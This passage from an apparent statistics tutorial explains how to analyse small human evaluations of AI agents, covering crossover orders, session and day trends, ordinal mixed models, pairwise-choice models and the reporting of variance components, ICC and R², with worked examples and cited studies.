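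For each treatment to follow every other equally often, an even number of treatments, *n*, needs only *n* orders, while an odd number needs 2*n*, according to *Experimental Designs Balanced for the Estimation of Residual Effects of Treatments*. Three agents therefore need all six possible orders, so six or 12 people can be divided evenly among them, but eight can't. Four agents need only four orders, such as ABCD, BDAC, CADB and DCBA, so eight people can be assigned two to each order. R Documentation's *Construction of Williams Designs* describes a function that generates these sets.

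If a study has three agents and eight people, six people can cover the six possible orders, and the other two should take mirror-image orders, such as ABC and CBA. A steady improvement or decline from session to session then still cancels, even though B comes second for four people and A and C for only two each. Period terms can adjust for the remaining session effects, but they use two degrees of freedom.

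For two agents with two sessions each, Penn State gives a useful set of four orders: ABBA, BAAB, AABB and BBAA. Across the set, each agent appears equally often in every position and follows itself as often as it follows the other agent. With eight participants, two can be assigned to each order.

### Trends within a session

Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026), in *Authorship Drift*, recorded how attitudes changed from turn to turn. They had 302 people write an essay with a language model's help. After every turn, participants rated on a seven-point scale how much they trusted the model to support them and how confident they were of completing the task alone. The study collected 1,410 turns, fewer than five per person on average.

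Trust rose by an average of 0.14 points per turn, and confidence in one's own ability (self-efficacy) fell by 0.16. Mixed models that allowed each person a different trend and adjusted each rating for the other gave slopes of 0.111 for trust and −0.115 for self-efficacy, with standard errors of 0.011 and 0.023. With eight similar participants, the standard errors would be about six times as large and neither trend would be significant.

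The trends come from short sessions and cannot continue for long. At 0.111 points per turn, trust would rise by more than three points over 30 turns, but it already averaged 6.00 out of 7. The interface also showed people their previous rating as a reference point, which probably made successive ratings more similar.

In a comparison of agents, a trend that is the same with both agents cancels out of the difference. An analyst who wants to know whether B gains on A during a session can fit

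`rating ~ agent * turn_c + (1 + agent + turn_c || participant)`

where `turn_c` is the turn number minus the session's average turn number. With complete sessions, this leaves the estimated agent effect at 0.40. If the analyst instead counts turns from zero at the start, the agent coefficient becomes the difference at the first turn, and its standard error rises from 0.21 to about 0.28. People may also differ in how B's advantage changes over the session. A test of that change then needs a random slope for the interaction and again has only about seven degrees of freedom. One straight line is usually as much as eight participants can support.

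### Trends over days

*From Momentary Emotion Inference to Sustained Emotion Support* (Quan, Ding and colleagues, September 2026) reports a longer study, in which 19 people used an emotional-support companion for 14 days. They completed 1,093 sessions, about four per person per day, and rated the companion's helpfulness from 1 to 7 after each one.

The mixed model had random intercepts for participant and for participant-day. The participant-day intercept accounts for the mood, and often the problem, that a person's sessions on the same day share. Helpfulness rose by 0.029 points per day (95% interval 0.011 to 0.048), and the weekly average went from 4.94 to 5.14.

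That interval assumes the same trend for everyone. Quan and colleagues fitted individual trends only in exploratory models, and the published table omits them. If daily trends varied between people with a standard deviation of 0.05, the standard error would rise from about 0.009 to 0.015, and the interval would just include zero. Participant-day intercepts do not prevent this, because they treat each day separately and so do not model a steady drift over two weeks.

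The cause of the rise is also unclear. The companion kept a memory of earlier sessions, so it had more to draw on each day. Users' messages also became about 4% shorter per day, and nine of the 19 users described adapting their wording or approach to the companion. One user could not tell whether the model had improved or "I interacted with it better". Five of the 24 people recruited had dropped out, and if they were the least satisfied, the remaining ratings are too favourable.

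### Agents that remember and agents that change

Unlike a drug, an agent may retain information about the person using it, so a second session with such an agent is not a repeat of the first. Memory does not always help. In the companion study, 12 of the 19 participants said the agent forgot earlier context, and nine said their corrections did not last.

Researchers should therefore clear an agent's memory before every session if they want to know how well it works for a new user. If memory is part of the product, they should keep it and include session number as a fixed effect, since the difference between agents may grow as their memories fill. In either case, the two agents need separate memories. Otherwise, agent B may benefit from what a participant told agent A, a carryover effect caused by the software.

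Providers can also update a model during the study. Suppose an update improves agent B by 0.5 points after four participants have finished. The average difference between the agents rises by 0.25 points and describes neither version. Participants also seem to disagree more than they do, because the slope standard deviation rises from 0.5 to about 0.57. Fixing the model version prevents this if the provider allows it. Otherwise, researchers should record the version and date of every session and treat a changed agent as a new condition.

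Ratings can change from day to day even if the agents stay the same. Smith, Hsu and colleagues (2022), in *Human Evaluation of Conversations is an Open Problem*, found that ratings of individual chatbots depended strongly on the day they were collected, perhaps because different online workers were available. They therefore collected ratings of all four chatbots at the same time. A small study should also avoid testing agent A one week and agent B the next, and should spread both starting orders (A first and B first) over the whole study period.

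### Rating every turn or the whole conversation

Researchers could avoid serial correlation between turns by asking for one rating at the end of each session. Smith and colleagues compared five ways of rating chatbots, some turn by turn and some by whole conversation, and found that none was clearly best. In one comparison, people judged whether a chatbot trained further on dialogue sounded more human than one without that training. The chatbot with more training won 93% of conversations when people chose between the two chatbots' replies at every turn, but only 54% when people read finished conversations side by side. In a comparison of a large and a small version of the same chatbot, the large one won 54% of the time when people chose at every turn and 66% when they gave ratings at the end of a conversation.

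In the same study, later turns predicted the final rating better than earlier ones did, so a final rating is not simply the average of the turns. This pattern suggests that people remember the end of a conversation best. The conversations had only six turns per speaker, and the beginning may count for even less after 30 turns.

Rating every turn can affect how participants work. In the 2026 writing study, 76.7% said the ratings had not affected how they worked with the model, but 19.2% said the ratings distracted them or made them more mindful of their choices. Park and colleagues suggest inferring trust from behaviour such as typing delays and editing pauses, although someone would first have to show that these signals track trust.

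For a study with eight participants, a single final rating per session would usually be too noisy. If it varied as much as a rating of one turn, the standard error of the agent difference would be 0.63 instead of 0.21. Researchers can collect both turn ratings and a final rating by adding one question per session. They then have to choose the main outcome in advance, because an agent that starts badly and finishes well can have a lower average turn rating than the other agent but a higher final rating.

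## What if the ratings are points on a short scale, or choices between agents?

Ratings from 1 to 5 are ordinal data, which means they only put replies in order. The steps between them may not be equal, since the top rating may cover everything from good to superb. The linear models described so far assume that a step from 3 to 4 is as large as a step from 4 to 5, so they can lead to wrong conclusions even with the right random effects.

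### Four thresholds on a hidden scale

Suppose each participant forms an opinion of every reply on a hidden continuous scale. The opinions about one agent vary from turn to turn with a standard deviation of 1. The participant gives a 1 if the opinion is below −1.5, a 2 up to −0.5, a 3 up to 0.5, a 4 up to 1.5, and a 5 above that. Everyone finds agent B better than agent A by exactly 0.5 on the hidden scale.

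A typical rater's opinions centre on 0 for A and 0.5 for B. A lenient rater's opinions centre on 2 for A and 2.5 for B. The normal distribution then gives the chance of each rating.

| Rater and agent | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical, agent A | 7% | 24% | 38% | 24% | 7% | 3.00 |
| Typical, agent B | 2% | 14% | 34% | 34% | 16% | 3.48 |
| Lenient, agent A | 0% | 1% | 6% | 24% | 69% | 4.62 |
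| Lenient, agent B | 0% | 0% | 2% | 14% | 84% | 4.82 |

The same hidden gap of 0.5 between A and B appears as 0.48 points in the typical rater's ratings and 0.20 in the lenient rater's, because the lenient rater already gives A the top rating on most turns and has little room to rate B higher.

If half of the participants are typical and half are lenient, a linear model will estimate an average difference of about 0.34 and a random slope with a standard deviation of about 0.14. The participants seem to disagree about the agents, although they differ only in leniency. Longer sessions don't help, because more turns only make the estimate of the lenient rater's 0.20 difference more precise.

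Some analysts standardise each participant's ratings by subtracting that person's mean and dividing by their standard deviation. In this example the two gaps become 0.46 and 0.36, closer in size but still unequal. *The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation* (2022) likewise warns that standardising does not work when the steps of a scale differ in width.

### The cumulative mixed model

An ordinal mixed model estimates the thresholds together with the agent effect. The usual version is the cumulative link mixed model, which describes the chance that participant *i* gives turn *t* with agent *j* a rating of *k* or lower:

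P(yᵢⱼₜ ≤ *k*) = F(τₖ − β₁xⱼ − u₀ᵢ − u₁ᵢxⱼ)

Here τₖ is the threshold between ratings *k* and *k* + 1, so a five-point scale has four thresholds. The agent effect β₁, the random intercept u₀ᵢ and the random slope u₁ᵢ have the same roles as in the linear model, but they now shift opinions on the hidden scale. F is the cumulative distribution function of the turn-to-turn noise. The probability of rating *k* is P(y ≤ *k*) − P(y ≤ *k* − 1).

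The formula has no overall average or residual variance because the hidden scale has no natural zero or unit, so the software sets both by convention. If the noise is normal with standard deviation 1, the model has a probit link, and β₁ is the difference between the agents on the hidden scale, measured in standard deviations of the noise. With a logit link, the noise follows the similar logistic distribution, and exp(β₁) is an odds ratio, the factor by which the odds of a rating above any given threshold are multiplied for agent B. *Better Assumptions, Stronger Conclusions* (Syiem and Velloso, 2026), a guide for researchers who study how people use computers, notes that the two links usually fit about equally well.

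In the R package ordinal, the call is

`clmm(rating ~ agent + (1 + agent | participant), data = ratings, link = "probit")`

where `rating` is an ordered category, not a number. If the ratings in the invented study came from rounding a hidden opinion to the nearest whole number, this model would aim to recover a difference of 0.40/1.2 = 0.33 and a slope standard deviation of 0.5/1.2 = 0.42. The preferences still vary more than the average difference, so an ordinal model does nothing to reduce the number of participants a study needs.

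The basic model makes two strong assumptions. The first is that participants may be more or less lenient, but the distances between thresholds are the same for everyone. The second is that switching from A to B shifts the distribution of opinions without changing its spread. An agent that alternates between brilliant and useless replies violates the second assumption. Syiem and Velloso describe extensions that let the spread differ between conditions, or let an effect differ from one threshold to the next, but these extensions add parameters.

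### Turning the estimates back into ratings

Few readers can picture a difference of 0.33 hidden standard deviations, so a paper should also give the predicted chance of each rating. Christensen's *A Tutorial on fitting Cumulative Link Mixed Models* shows how, using a dataset about as small as one from an agent evaluation. Nine judges each rated the bitterness of eight bottles of white wine from 1 to 5, two from each of four winemaking methods, for 72 ratings. The logit model has a random intercept for each judge, with a standard deviation of 1.13. The thresholds are −1.62, 1.51, 4.23 and 6.09, and crushing the grapes warm rather than cold shifts the hidden bitterness by 3.06.

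For an average judge and a cold wine made without contact between juice and skins, the chance of a rating of 2 or lower is 1/(1 + exp(−1.51)) = 0.82. The same formula gives a 0.17 chance of a 1, which leaves 0.65 for a 2. For a warm wine, the formula uses each threshold minus 3.06.

| Average judge | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cold | 17% | 65% | 17% | 1% | 0% |
| Warm | 1% | 17% | 59% | 19% | 5% |

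By the same calculation, an average judge gives the cold wine a rating of 3 or higher 18% of the time. A judge at the 95th percentile does so 59% of the time, and one at the 5th percentile does so 3% of the time.

These predictions are for a particular judge and differ from the share of all ratings that fall in a category. In the threshold example, a typical rater gives agent B a 5 on 16% of turns. If leniency varied around that rater with a standard deviation of 1, 24% of B's ratings from the whole population would be 5s, because lenient people add more 5s than strict people take away. A paper should state whether it reports percentages for a typical rater or for the whole population.

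### How badly can a linear model go wrong?

*Analyzing ordinal data with metric models* (Liddell and Kruschke, 2018) surveyed articles that mentioned Likert scales in three leading psychology journals. All the articles that analysed ordinal data (68, according to *Ordinal Models*) used methods that treat ratings as numeric measurements. The paper then showed that these methods can find false differences, miss real ones, and even reverse the order of two groups.

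Reversals can arise when one group's opinions vary more than the other's. With the thresholds above, suppose that opinions of agent A have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, while opinions of agent B have a mean of 1.2 and a standard deviation of 2. B is better on average on the hidden scale, yet its average rating is 3.79 and A's is 3.93. This happens because B's best replies can earn no more than a 5, while its worst ones pull the average down. The basic cumulative model would not reliably fix this, because it assumes equal spreads. Researchers who care more about avoiding bad replies than about the hidden average may prefer the ranking by average rating.

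Howcroft and Rieser (2021), in *What happens if you treat ordinal ratings as interval data?*, examined how the linear assumption affects evaluations of language systems. They fitted ordinal models to existing ratings of computer-generated text and used the estimated variances and thresholds to simulate comparisons between two systems. The simulated designs had 50, 100 or 500 items per system and three or ten ratings per text, with each participant rating 25 items. Both the linear and the ordinal model had random intercepts and slopes for participants and items.

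The ordinal model had more power than the linear model throughout, especially when effects were small and the variance was high. With 50 items, it did about as well as the linear model with 100. Its advantage nearly disappeared when the variance was extremely low.

A study with eight participants should not count on so large a gain. Howcroft and Rieser generated their data from an ordinal model, which favours that model, and ran only 100 simulations per design. They compared power without reporting false-positive rates. The linear model also faced a stricter test, because its p-values came from *lmerTest*, which corrects for small samples, while the ordinal model's came from a normal distribution. This difference can matter in the smallest design, which has only about 12 participants (50 items × 2 systems × 3 ratings / 25), but it cannot explain the whole advantage, because the ordinal model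 also did better in designs with hundreds of participants.

### When the linear model gives the same answer

Many researchers say the choice between linear and ordinal models rarely matters in practice. Jones (2021) favours ordinal models but cites earlier work in which linear regression lost little when a scale had five or more points. In *Know Your Audience* (2024), a study of plain-language summaries of research, linear and ordinal mixed models of readers' ratings gave similar p-values.

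Thompson, Waller and colleagues (2026), in *Are Caption Metrics Broken?*, made a fuller comparison. They asked 216 deaf and hard-of-hearing people to rate television captions from 1 to 7, then refitted three of their linear mixed models as ordinal models. The conclusions matched for every term except the one borderline result, a three-way interaction whose p-value fell from 0.056 to 0.018. The agreement held even for ratings of understanding, where up to 37% of the answers in a condition were at the top of the scale. But most of the effects were so large that almost any method would have found them.

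Syiem and Velloso report two more disagreements in the same direction. They reanalysed a virtual-reality experiment with 102 people and nine workload questions. The original analyses of variance found no significant differences between four ways of learning a task, while ordinal models found one for physical demand (*p* = 0.019) and one for stress (*p* = 0.037). This is weak evidence for the ordinal method, because the analyses of variance tested all four conditions at once, whereas the ordinal models compared each of three conditions with the fourth on every question. That makes 27 uncorrected comparisons, and we would expect one or two to be significant by chance.

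Researchers also disagree about scores that average several questions. Rensis Likert, who invented the scales, recommended adding up the answers, and some statisticians still defend treating the totals as measurements. Liddell and Kruschke found that averaging does not even reduce the problem. The two sides are partly addressing different problems. Averaging makes the noise closer to a normal distribution, which helps a t-test, but it does not undo the compression at the ends of the scale, so the lenient rater's average gap stays at 0.20.

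The amount of compression depends on where the ratings lie. In the invented study they centre on 4.6 of 7, well away from the ends. If participants round a hidden opinion to the nearest whole number, a true gap of 0.40 appears as 0.39 for a person of average leniency and as 0.30 for someone two standard deviations more lenient. This difference is small compared with the real variation in preferences (standard deviation 0.5), so the linear model is adequate here. In other studies, a histogram of each participant's ratings shows whether they are also well away from the ends. If several people give mostly 6s and 7s, the ordinal model is the better choice for the main analysis.

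Switching to a rank-based test does not always avoid the assumption that steps on the scale are equal. The Wilcoxon signed-rank test, for example, relies on it because it subtracts one score from the other before ranking the differences. In a sample of 94 papers from a leading 2024 conference on human-computer interaction, Syiem and Velloso found that 319 of 527 tests of ordinal data relied on this assumption, and that only eight analyses used a cumulative mixed model.

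### What fails with few participants

The ordinal model has to estimate thresholds as well as variances, and a small study may have very few ratings near some thresholds. In the invented study, about nine of the 480 ratings would be a 1, mostly from the one or two strictest people, so the lowest threshold would depend largely on their rating habits. In the virtual-reality experiment, only one of the 102 people gave the lowest rating for usefulness, and the lowest threshold had a standard error of 0.44, compared with 0.24 for the highest.

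If nobody chooses a point on the scale, the software drops it. Syiem and Velloso fitted a model to 90 ratings from 30 people on a scale from 0 to 10. That scale should have ten thresholds, but they got estimates for only seven. A model like this can never predict the points nobody chose, and its results are hard to compare with those from a study where people used the full scale.

Some participants use only two points of the scale. Suppose one person rates half of their turns 4 and the other half 5. With the thresholds from the example, the model predicts a 5 half of the time for a person whose opinions centre on 1.5, but it also predicts a 3 or lower on 16% of turns, or about ten of 60, and this person never gives those ratings. Their thresholds are evidently further apart than other people's, or their opinions vary less, and the basic model allows for neither. Giving everyone their own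 thresholds would fix the fit but would take 32 thresholds for eight people on a five-point scale. A person who gives every reply a 5 provides almost no information about which agent they prefer.

The simplest remedy is to merge a rare rating with its neighbour, for instance by counting 1s and 2s together. If the cumulative model is right, merging doesn't change what the agent effect means and loses only a little precision. The analyst should decide which ratings to merge without looking at which agent received which ratings. *Regression Models for Ordinal Data* (Christensen, 2026), the manual of the ordinal package, describes another option, which is to space the thresholds equally. A seven-point scale then needs two threshold parameters instead of six. A Bayesian ordinal model can keep flexible thresholds and use priors to stabilize both the thresholds and the slope variance.

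The p-values may also be too small, because the package uses ordinary maximum likelihood instead of REML and tests the agent effect against a normal distribution. In the linear version of the invented study, that combination would give about 11% false positives instead of 5%. An analyst with eight participants should therefore also run a paired t-test on the average ratings, and be suspicious if only the ordinal model shows a difference.

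In *Sufficient Sample Size and Power in Multilevel Ordinal Logistic Regression Models*, Ali, Ali and colleagues (2016) simulated patients grouped by doctor and needed at least 50 groups to reach 80% power. That number depends on the effects they simulated, so it isn't a general minimum, but it is far more than eight.

### Choices between agents

Researchers can avoid rating scales by showing participants one reply from each agent and asking which is better. A participant's leniency then doesn't affect the results, because even someone who likes every reply has to choose one.

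The standard model for such data is the Bradley-Terry model. It gives each agent a strength λ, and the log-odds of choosing B over A are the difference between the two strengths:

log [P(B) / P(A)] = λ_B − λ_A

A difference of zero means that people choose each agent half of the time, and a difference of 1 means that they choose B 73% of the time. This is a logistic regression, so it becomes a mixed model once it has random effects. For two agents, the lme4 formula is

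`glmer(chose_B ~ side + (1 | participant), family = binomial)`

where `side` records whether B's reply was on the left (+1/2) or the right (−1/2), in case people favour one side. The random intercept now describes how strongly each participant prefers B, which was the job of the random slope in the models of ratings. The meaning depends on how the analyst codes the outcome. If the outcome were "chose the left reply", the same `(1 | participant)` would capture only a habit of picking the left side, and the model would leave out differences in preference.

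Ignoring differences between participants makes the evidence look stronger than it is. Suppose that the eight participants in the invented study make 30 choices each, and pick whichever reply they would have rated higher on a continuous scale. They would choose B about 59% of the time, or 141 times out of 240. A test that treats the choices as independent gives a p-value below 0.01. But someone whose preference for B is one standard deviation below average would choose B only 48% of the time, and someone one standard deviation above average would choose it 70% of the time. A t-test on the eight individual percentages allows for this variation and gives a p-value of about 0.12, with an interval from 47% to 71%.

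The ratings gave a p-value of 0.10 in the same study, so choices lose a little information here. Choices also cannot show whether both replies were good or both bad. In a long conversation, the participant can continue from only one of the two replies, so the other agent must carry on from a reply it did not write.

Near-unanimous choices are hard to model in small studies. If all eight participants choose B every time, the estimated log-odds grow without limit, a problem known as separation. *Intonation Perception in Real and Synthetic Speech across Varying Familiarity Levels* (2026), a pilot study of speech, faced the same risk because listeners answered more than 95% of questions correctly. It switched to Firth's method, a corrected logistic regression that keeps estimates finite. But standard versions of that method have no random effects, so they treat one person's answers as independent.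 A Bayesian mixed model with moderate priors can include random effects and still keep the estimates finite.

### Choosing a voice for customer service

*Human-Likeness and Conversational Preference Diverge for Synthesized Agent Speech in Customer-Service Calls* (Girard, D'Avirro and colleagues, 2026) uses a model of this kind to compare six commercial text-to-speech systems. Each system spoke 120 turns that actors had improvised as customer-service representatives, using eight voices per system. Listeners heard the customer's preceding turn and then two versions of the reply. One group chose the agent that sounded more like a real person, and another group chose the agent they would rather talk to.

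In the first study, 455 listeners compared the systems with one another and made 13,649 choices. The model predicts the log-odds of choosing the first clip, *a*, over the second, *b*, for listener ℓ:

α₀ + α_ℓ + η_a − η_b

The first two terms allow for a general tendency to pick the first or second clip and for each listener's own such tendency. The strength η of a clip is the sum of four parts, one each for the system, the voice, the particular recording and the listener's own view of that system, which corresponds to a random slope.

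The two questions ranked the systems differently. Rime's system had a 68% chance of beating an average system when people judged which sounded more human, but only a 49% chance when they chose which they would rather talk to. Google's had a 33% chance on sounding human and a 49% chance on preference. OpenAI's came last on both questions, and Cartesia's came first on preference and nearly tied for first on sounding human.

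In the second study, 199 listeners compared each system with the original actor. They chose the system 19% of the time when asked which sounded human and 36% when asked which they would rather talk to. On the second question, they chose Cartesia's system 49% of the time (interval 42% to 57%), about as often as the actor.

These percentages are not directly comparable across the two studies, because the first study's are for a typical listener, voice and recording, while the second's are averages over all listeners, voices and recordings. Such averages lie closer to 50%. For example, if a typical listener has a 73% chance of choosing a system and listeners' log-odds vary with a standard deviation of 2, the average chance over listeners is about 66%.

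Voices differed nearly as much as systems did. The standard deviation between voices of the same system was 0.82 times that between systems for sounding human, and 0.73 times for preference. A test with one voice per system could therefore easily rank the systems according to which voices happened to be chosen. For sounding human, averaging over eight voices per system reduces the error from voice choice from 0.82 to about 0.29 times the standard deviation between systems. Adding listeners would not reduce this error.

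Girard and colleagues also checked whether software could replace the listeners. Of three automatic measures of naturalness, two gave higher scores to the clips that people found less human, and none reliably predicted which agent people would rather talk to. All three scored the human actors below every synthetic system. On both questions, listeners tended to choose faster speech with fewer pauses between clauses, but they tended to choose more varied pitch only when deciding whom to talk to. The systems read out words that human actors had improvised, so the results are about the voices, not the replies an AI agent would write.

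## How should variance components and model fit be reported?

A reader who sees only "B scored 0.40 points higher, *p* = 0.10" cannot tell whether the analyst included a random slope, how much the eight participants disagreed, or how many people a follow-up study would need. These all depend on the variance components, which papers often leave out. Meteyard and Davies (2020), in *Best practice guidance for linear mixed-effects models in psychological science*, reviewed 400 papers published between 2013 and 2016 and found that they often omitted key information. Many of the 163 researchers they surveyed were also unsure how to use these models. Meteyard and Davies argue that there is no single correct way to build a mixed model, so papers should print the complete model output to show which choices the analyst made.

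### Standard deviations in rating points

Software usually prints variances, which are in squared rating points. Standard deviations are easier to interpret because they are in rating points. A reader can compare the slope standard deviation of 0.5 directly with the average difference of 0.40 and see that some people probably prefer A.

The paper also has to state how the analyst coded the agents. With the same ratings, using −1 and +1 instead of −1/2 and +1/2 would halve the agent effect to 0.20 and the slope standard deviation to 0.25. The paper also has to report the number of groups used to estimate each variance component, which here is eight participants, not 480 ratings.

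The units of a random-effect standard deviation are easy to confuse, as an example from Meteyard and Davies shows. Ten people with aphasia, a language disorder, each named 175 pictures four times, with a different cue each time. The random intercepts had a standard deviation of 1.26, which Meteyard and Davies call quite large because accuracy runs from 0 to 1. But a standard deviation on that scale can't exceed 0.5, so the figure must be in log-odds, the units of logistic regression. If a typical person named half of the pictures correctly, someone one standard deviation better would name 78% correctly.

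The same example includes correlations between random effects, but ten people are too few to estimate them precisely. People with higher accuracy tended to show a stronger effect of word length, with a correlation of 0.34. Even if the study had measured everyone's accuracy and length effect perfectly, the 95% interval would run from about −0.37 to 0.80.

### How precisely can eight people show disagreement?

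The eight B-minus-A differences in the invented study have a standard deviation of 0.59. If they come from a normal distribution, their sum of squared deviations divided by the true variance follows a chi-squared distribution with seven degrees of freedom, the middle 95% of which lies between 1.69 and 16.01. The sum here is 7 × 0.346 = 2.42, so the 95% interval for the standard deviation runs from √(2.42/16.01) = 0.39 to √(2.42/1.69) = 1.20.

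These differences still contain turn-to-turn noise with a variance of 0.096. Subtracting that variance from the square of each limit and taking the square root gives an interval of about 0.24 to 1.16 for the slope standard deviation. The estimate that one person in five prefers A is therefore very uncertain. Even if the average difference were exactly 0.40, the share preferring A would be about 4% at the lower limit and 36% at the upper one.

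Quadrupling the number of turns would narrow the interval only to 0.31–1.05, whereas using 80 participants with the original 30 turns per agent would narrow it to 0.40–0.62.

This calculation requires balanced data. For other studies, analysts mostly use one of three methods.

A profile interval comes from fixing the slope standard deviation at a series of values and refitting the rest of the model at each one. The interval contains every value for which twice the log-likelihood is less than 3.84 below its maximum. A parametric bootstrap refits the model to thousands of simulated studies and takes the middle 95% of the estimates. A Bayesian interval comes from the posterior distribution, so it depends on the prior.

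| Method | 95% interval for the slope standard deviation |
|---|---|
| Chi-squared, with noise subtracted | 0.24 to 1.16 |
| Profile, maximum likelihood | 0.19 to 0.94 |
| Parametric bootstrap | 0 to 0.83 |
| Bayesian, half-normal prior with scale 1 | 0.22 to 1.13 |
| Bayesian, half-normal prior with scale 0.2 | 0.08 to 0.57 |

The profile interval is lower than the chi-squared one because lme4 calculates it by ordinary maximum likelihood, even if the analyst fitted the model by REML. In studies like this one, the profile interval would contain the true value about 92% of the time, and the bootstrap interval only about 88%. If the eight participants happen to agree more than people usually do, the bootstrap's simulated participants also agree too much, and its upper limit is too low. The last row shows how strongly a narrow prior can limit the result.

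Some programs print a standard error for the variance instead. Adding and subtracting about two standard errors gives an interval of −0.11 to 0.61 for the slope variance, but a variance cannot be negative. The distribution of a variance estimate from eight people is far too skewed for this method.

An estimate of zero needs an interval too. If the eight differences had a variance of only 0.08, the software would report a slope standard deviation of zero. The chi-squared method would give an interval from 0 to 0.49, which almost includes the true value of 0.5.

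### Testing for zero variance

A likelihood-ratio test of whether the slope variance is zero needs a different reference distribution from the usual chi-squared, because a variance estimate cannot be negative. If the true variance is zero and samples are large, about half of all studies will estimate it as exactly zero and get a test statistic of zero. In the other half, the statistic follows the usual chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom, so the correct p-value is half the one from the standard table.

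For example, a statistic of 3.0 has a p-value of 0.083 by the standard table and 0.042 after the correction. In the invented study the statistic is 8.9, and the p-values are 0.003 and 0.0014. If the model also estimates the correlation between intercept and slope, removing the slope removes two parameters, so the reference distribution is an equal mixture of chi-squared distributions with one and two degrees of freedom.

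Halving the p-value is only approximately right for eight participants, because if the true variance were zero, the variance estimate would be zero in about 57% of studies rather than half. For balanced data, the F-test of the participant-by-agent mean square is exact and gives a p-value of about 0.001. For unbalanced data, the analyst can simulate the reference distribution.

The test provides good evidence that these people's preferences differ, but it doesn't measure how much, so the paper should also report the interval.

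### One variance for two unlike groups

A variance component can also hide differences between groups. Manglik, Kalmath and colleagues (2026), in *Insights Generator*, built a system that analyses records of an AI agent's work and writes a report on its recurring failures. To test the reports, they asked 12 software engineers to improve an agent that edits spreadsheets. Six received a report from the new system and six from a rival system. The researchers then ran each engineer's version of the agent three times on 100 new tasks. The first group's agents solved 57.4% of tasks on average, and the second group's solved 43.2%.

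Manglik and colleagues fit a mixed model with a random intercept for each engineer, which has a variance of 53.3, and a residual variance of 8.8 between runs. The ICC is therefore 53.3 / 62.1 = 0.86, so three runs of one engineer's agent provide little more information than a single run. The model's p-value, based on the normal distribution, is 0.001. They point out that this is too small with only 12 people and rely instead on a t-test that allows unequal variances, which gives 0.016.

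They also report the standard deviation of the engineers' scores in each group, which was 3.69 with the new system's report and 9.95 with the rival's. The model's single variance is an average of two very different ones. After subtracting the noise between runs, engineers differed with a standard deviation of about 3.3 in the first group and 9.8 in the second, while the model implies 7.3 for both. An analyst can estimate the two separately with

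`score ~ arm + (0 + new | participant) + (0 + rival | participant)`

where `new` is 1 for engineers with the new report and 0 for the others, and `rival` is the reverse.

The paper's other figures suggest that engineers' results looked more consistent with the new reports because of a single engineer in the rival group. Manglik and colleagues repeated their test 12 times, leaving out a different engineer each time, and the difference between the groups ranged from 12.4 to 17.9 points. Only a very high score in the rival group can explain the 17.9. These figures imply that one engineer with the rival report must have scored about 62%, while the other five averaged about 39.5%. Without that engineer, the two standard deviations would be about 4.5 and 3.7. A plot of all 12 scores would have shown the outlier immediately.

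The difference in averages remained statistically significant in all of these repeated tests, with p-values of at most 0.048. But all six engineers in each group read the same report, so the study cannot show how much results vary between reports by the same system.

### Which ICC?

The same paper shows why a report should state whether its ICC describes a single rater or an average of raters. Twelve experts rated 23 findings from the two reports, and the paper gives an ICC of 0.60, which describes the average of all 12 experts' ratings. The standard conversion gives an ICC for a single expert of 0.60 / (12 − 11 × 0.60), or about 0.11. The experts hardly agreed with one another, although their average was moderately reliable.

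In *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025) propose reporting an ICC whenever researchers test agents on a benchmark. The groups are questions, and the repeated measurements are one agent's attempts at each question. They also recommend reporting the accuracy, the variance between attempts, and the numbers of questions and attempts. In one of their tests, GPT-4o with web search attempted each of the hardest questions in the GAIA benchmark 64 times and was right 6.6% of the time. The ICC was 0.30, so most of the variation was between attempts at the same question.

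Their full list is more useful than the ICC alone. Mustahsan and colleagues call an ICC below 0.50 poor reliability, but an agent with a 95% chance of solving each question would have an ICC of zero, because no question was harder than another. They also calculate the variance between questions from each question's average score, without subtracting the noise in those averages. With 64 attempts this hardly matters, but with eight it would raise a true ICC of 0.30 to about 0.36. In the invented study, failing to subtract the noise would give a slope standard deviation of 0.59 instead of 0.50.

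### Marginal and conditional R²

In ordinary regression, R² is the share of the variance that the predictors explain. Shinichi Nakagawa and Holger Schielzeth proposed two versions for mixed models in 2013. Marginal R² counts only the fixed effects as explained variance, while conditional R² counts the random effects as well:

marginal R² = F / (F + R + σ²)

conditional R² = (F + R) / (F + R + σ²)

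*F* is the variance of the fixed-effect predictions, *R* is the variance due to the random effects, and σ² is the residual variance.

In the invented study, the fixed effects predict 4.4 for every rating of A and 4.8 for every rating of B. Each prediction is 0.2 from their average, so *F* is 0.2², or 0.04. *R* is 0.64 + 0.25/4, or about 0.70, and the total is 2.18. Marginal R² is therefore 0.02 and conditional R² is 0.34.

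The conditional R² of 0.34 mostly reflects differences in leniency between participants. If all eight were equally lenient and everything else stayed the same, it would fall to about 0.07, but the comparison between agents would be just as precise. Conditional R² is also a poor guide to whether the model is right. Dropping the random slope would lower it only to 0.31, but would make the standard error of the agent effect about half what it should be.

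The marginal R² of 0.02 is small partly because individual ratings are noisy, so it does not show that the difference between the agents is unimportant. Whether a difference of 0.40 points on a seven-point scale matters depends on what the agents are for.

Standardised effect sizes have a similar problem. Dividing 0.40 by the residual standard deviation gives 0.33, and dividing it by the standard deviation of the eight differences gives 0.68. With four times as many turns, the second figure would rise to 0.76 even if the agents and people stayed the same. Brysbaert and Debeer (2025), in *How to Run Linear Mixed Effects Analysis for Pairwise Comparisons?*, found that partial eta squared, a popular measure, is even less informative for mixed models than for analysis of variance, and proposed an alternative called eta squared within. A paper that uses any such measure should state which variance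 is in the denominator and also report the difference in rating points.

### What the fixed effects explain in two larger studies

In *SENSE-7*, Suh, Le and colleagues (2025) asked 109 employees of a technology company to use an AI agent for everyday problems and rate how empathetic it was. Each person used one of four agents, and together they completed 695 conversations. The model of the overall rating has a marginal R² of 0.294 and a conditional R² of 0.498.

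These two figures are enough to calculate an ICC. Participants account for 0.498 − 0.294 = 0.204 of the total variance, and everything except the fixed effects accounts for 1 − 0.294 = 0.706. The ICC is the ratio of the two, 0.29, which is the correlation between two conversations by the same person after adjusting for the fixed effects. The paper also lists a participant variance of 0.155 under the label "Group Var". Dividing this by 0.204 gives a total variance of 0.76, so the residual variance, which the paper does not report, must be about 0.38. On the five-point scale, the standard deviation is therefore 0.39 between participants and about 0.62 between conversations by the same participant.

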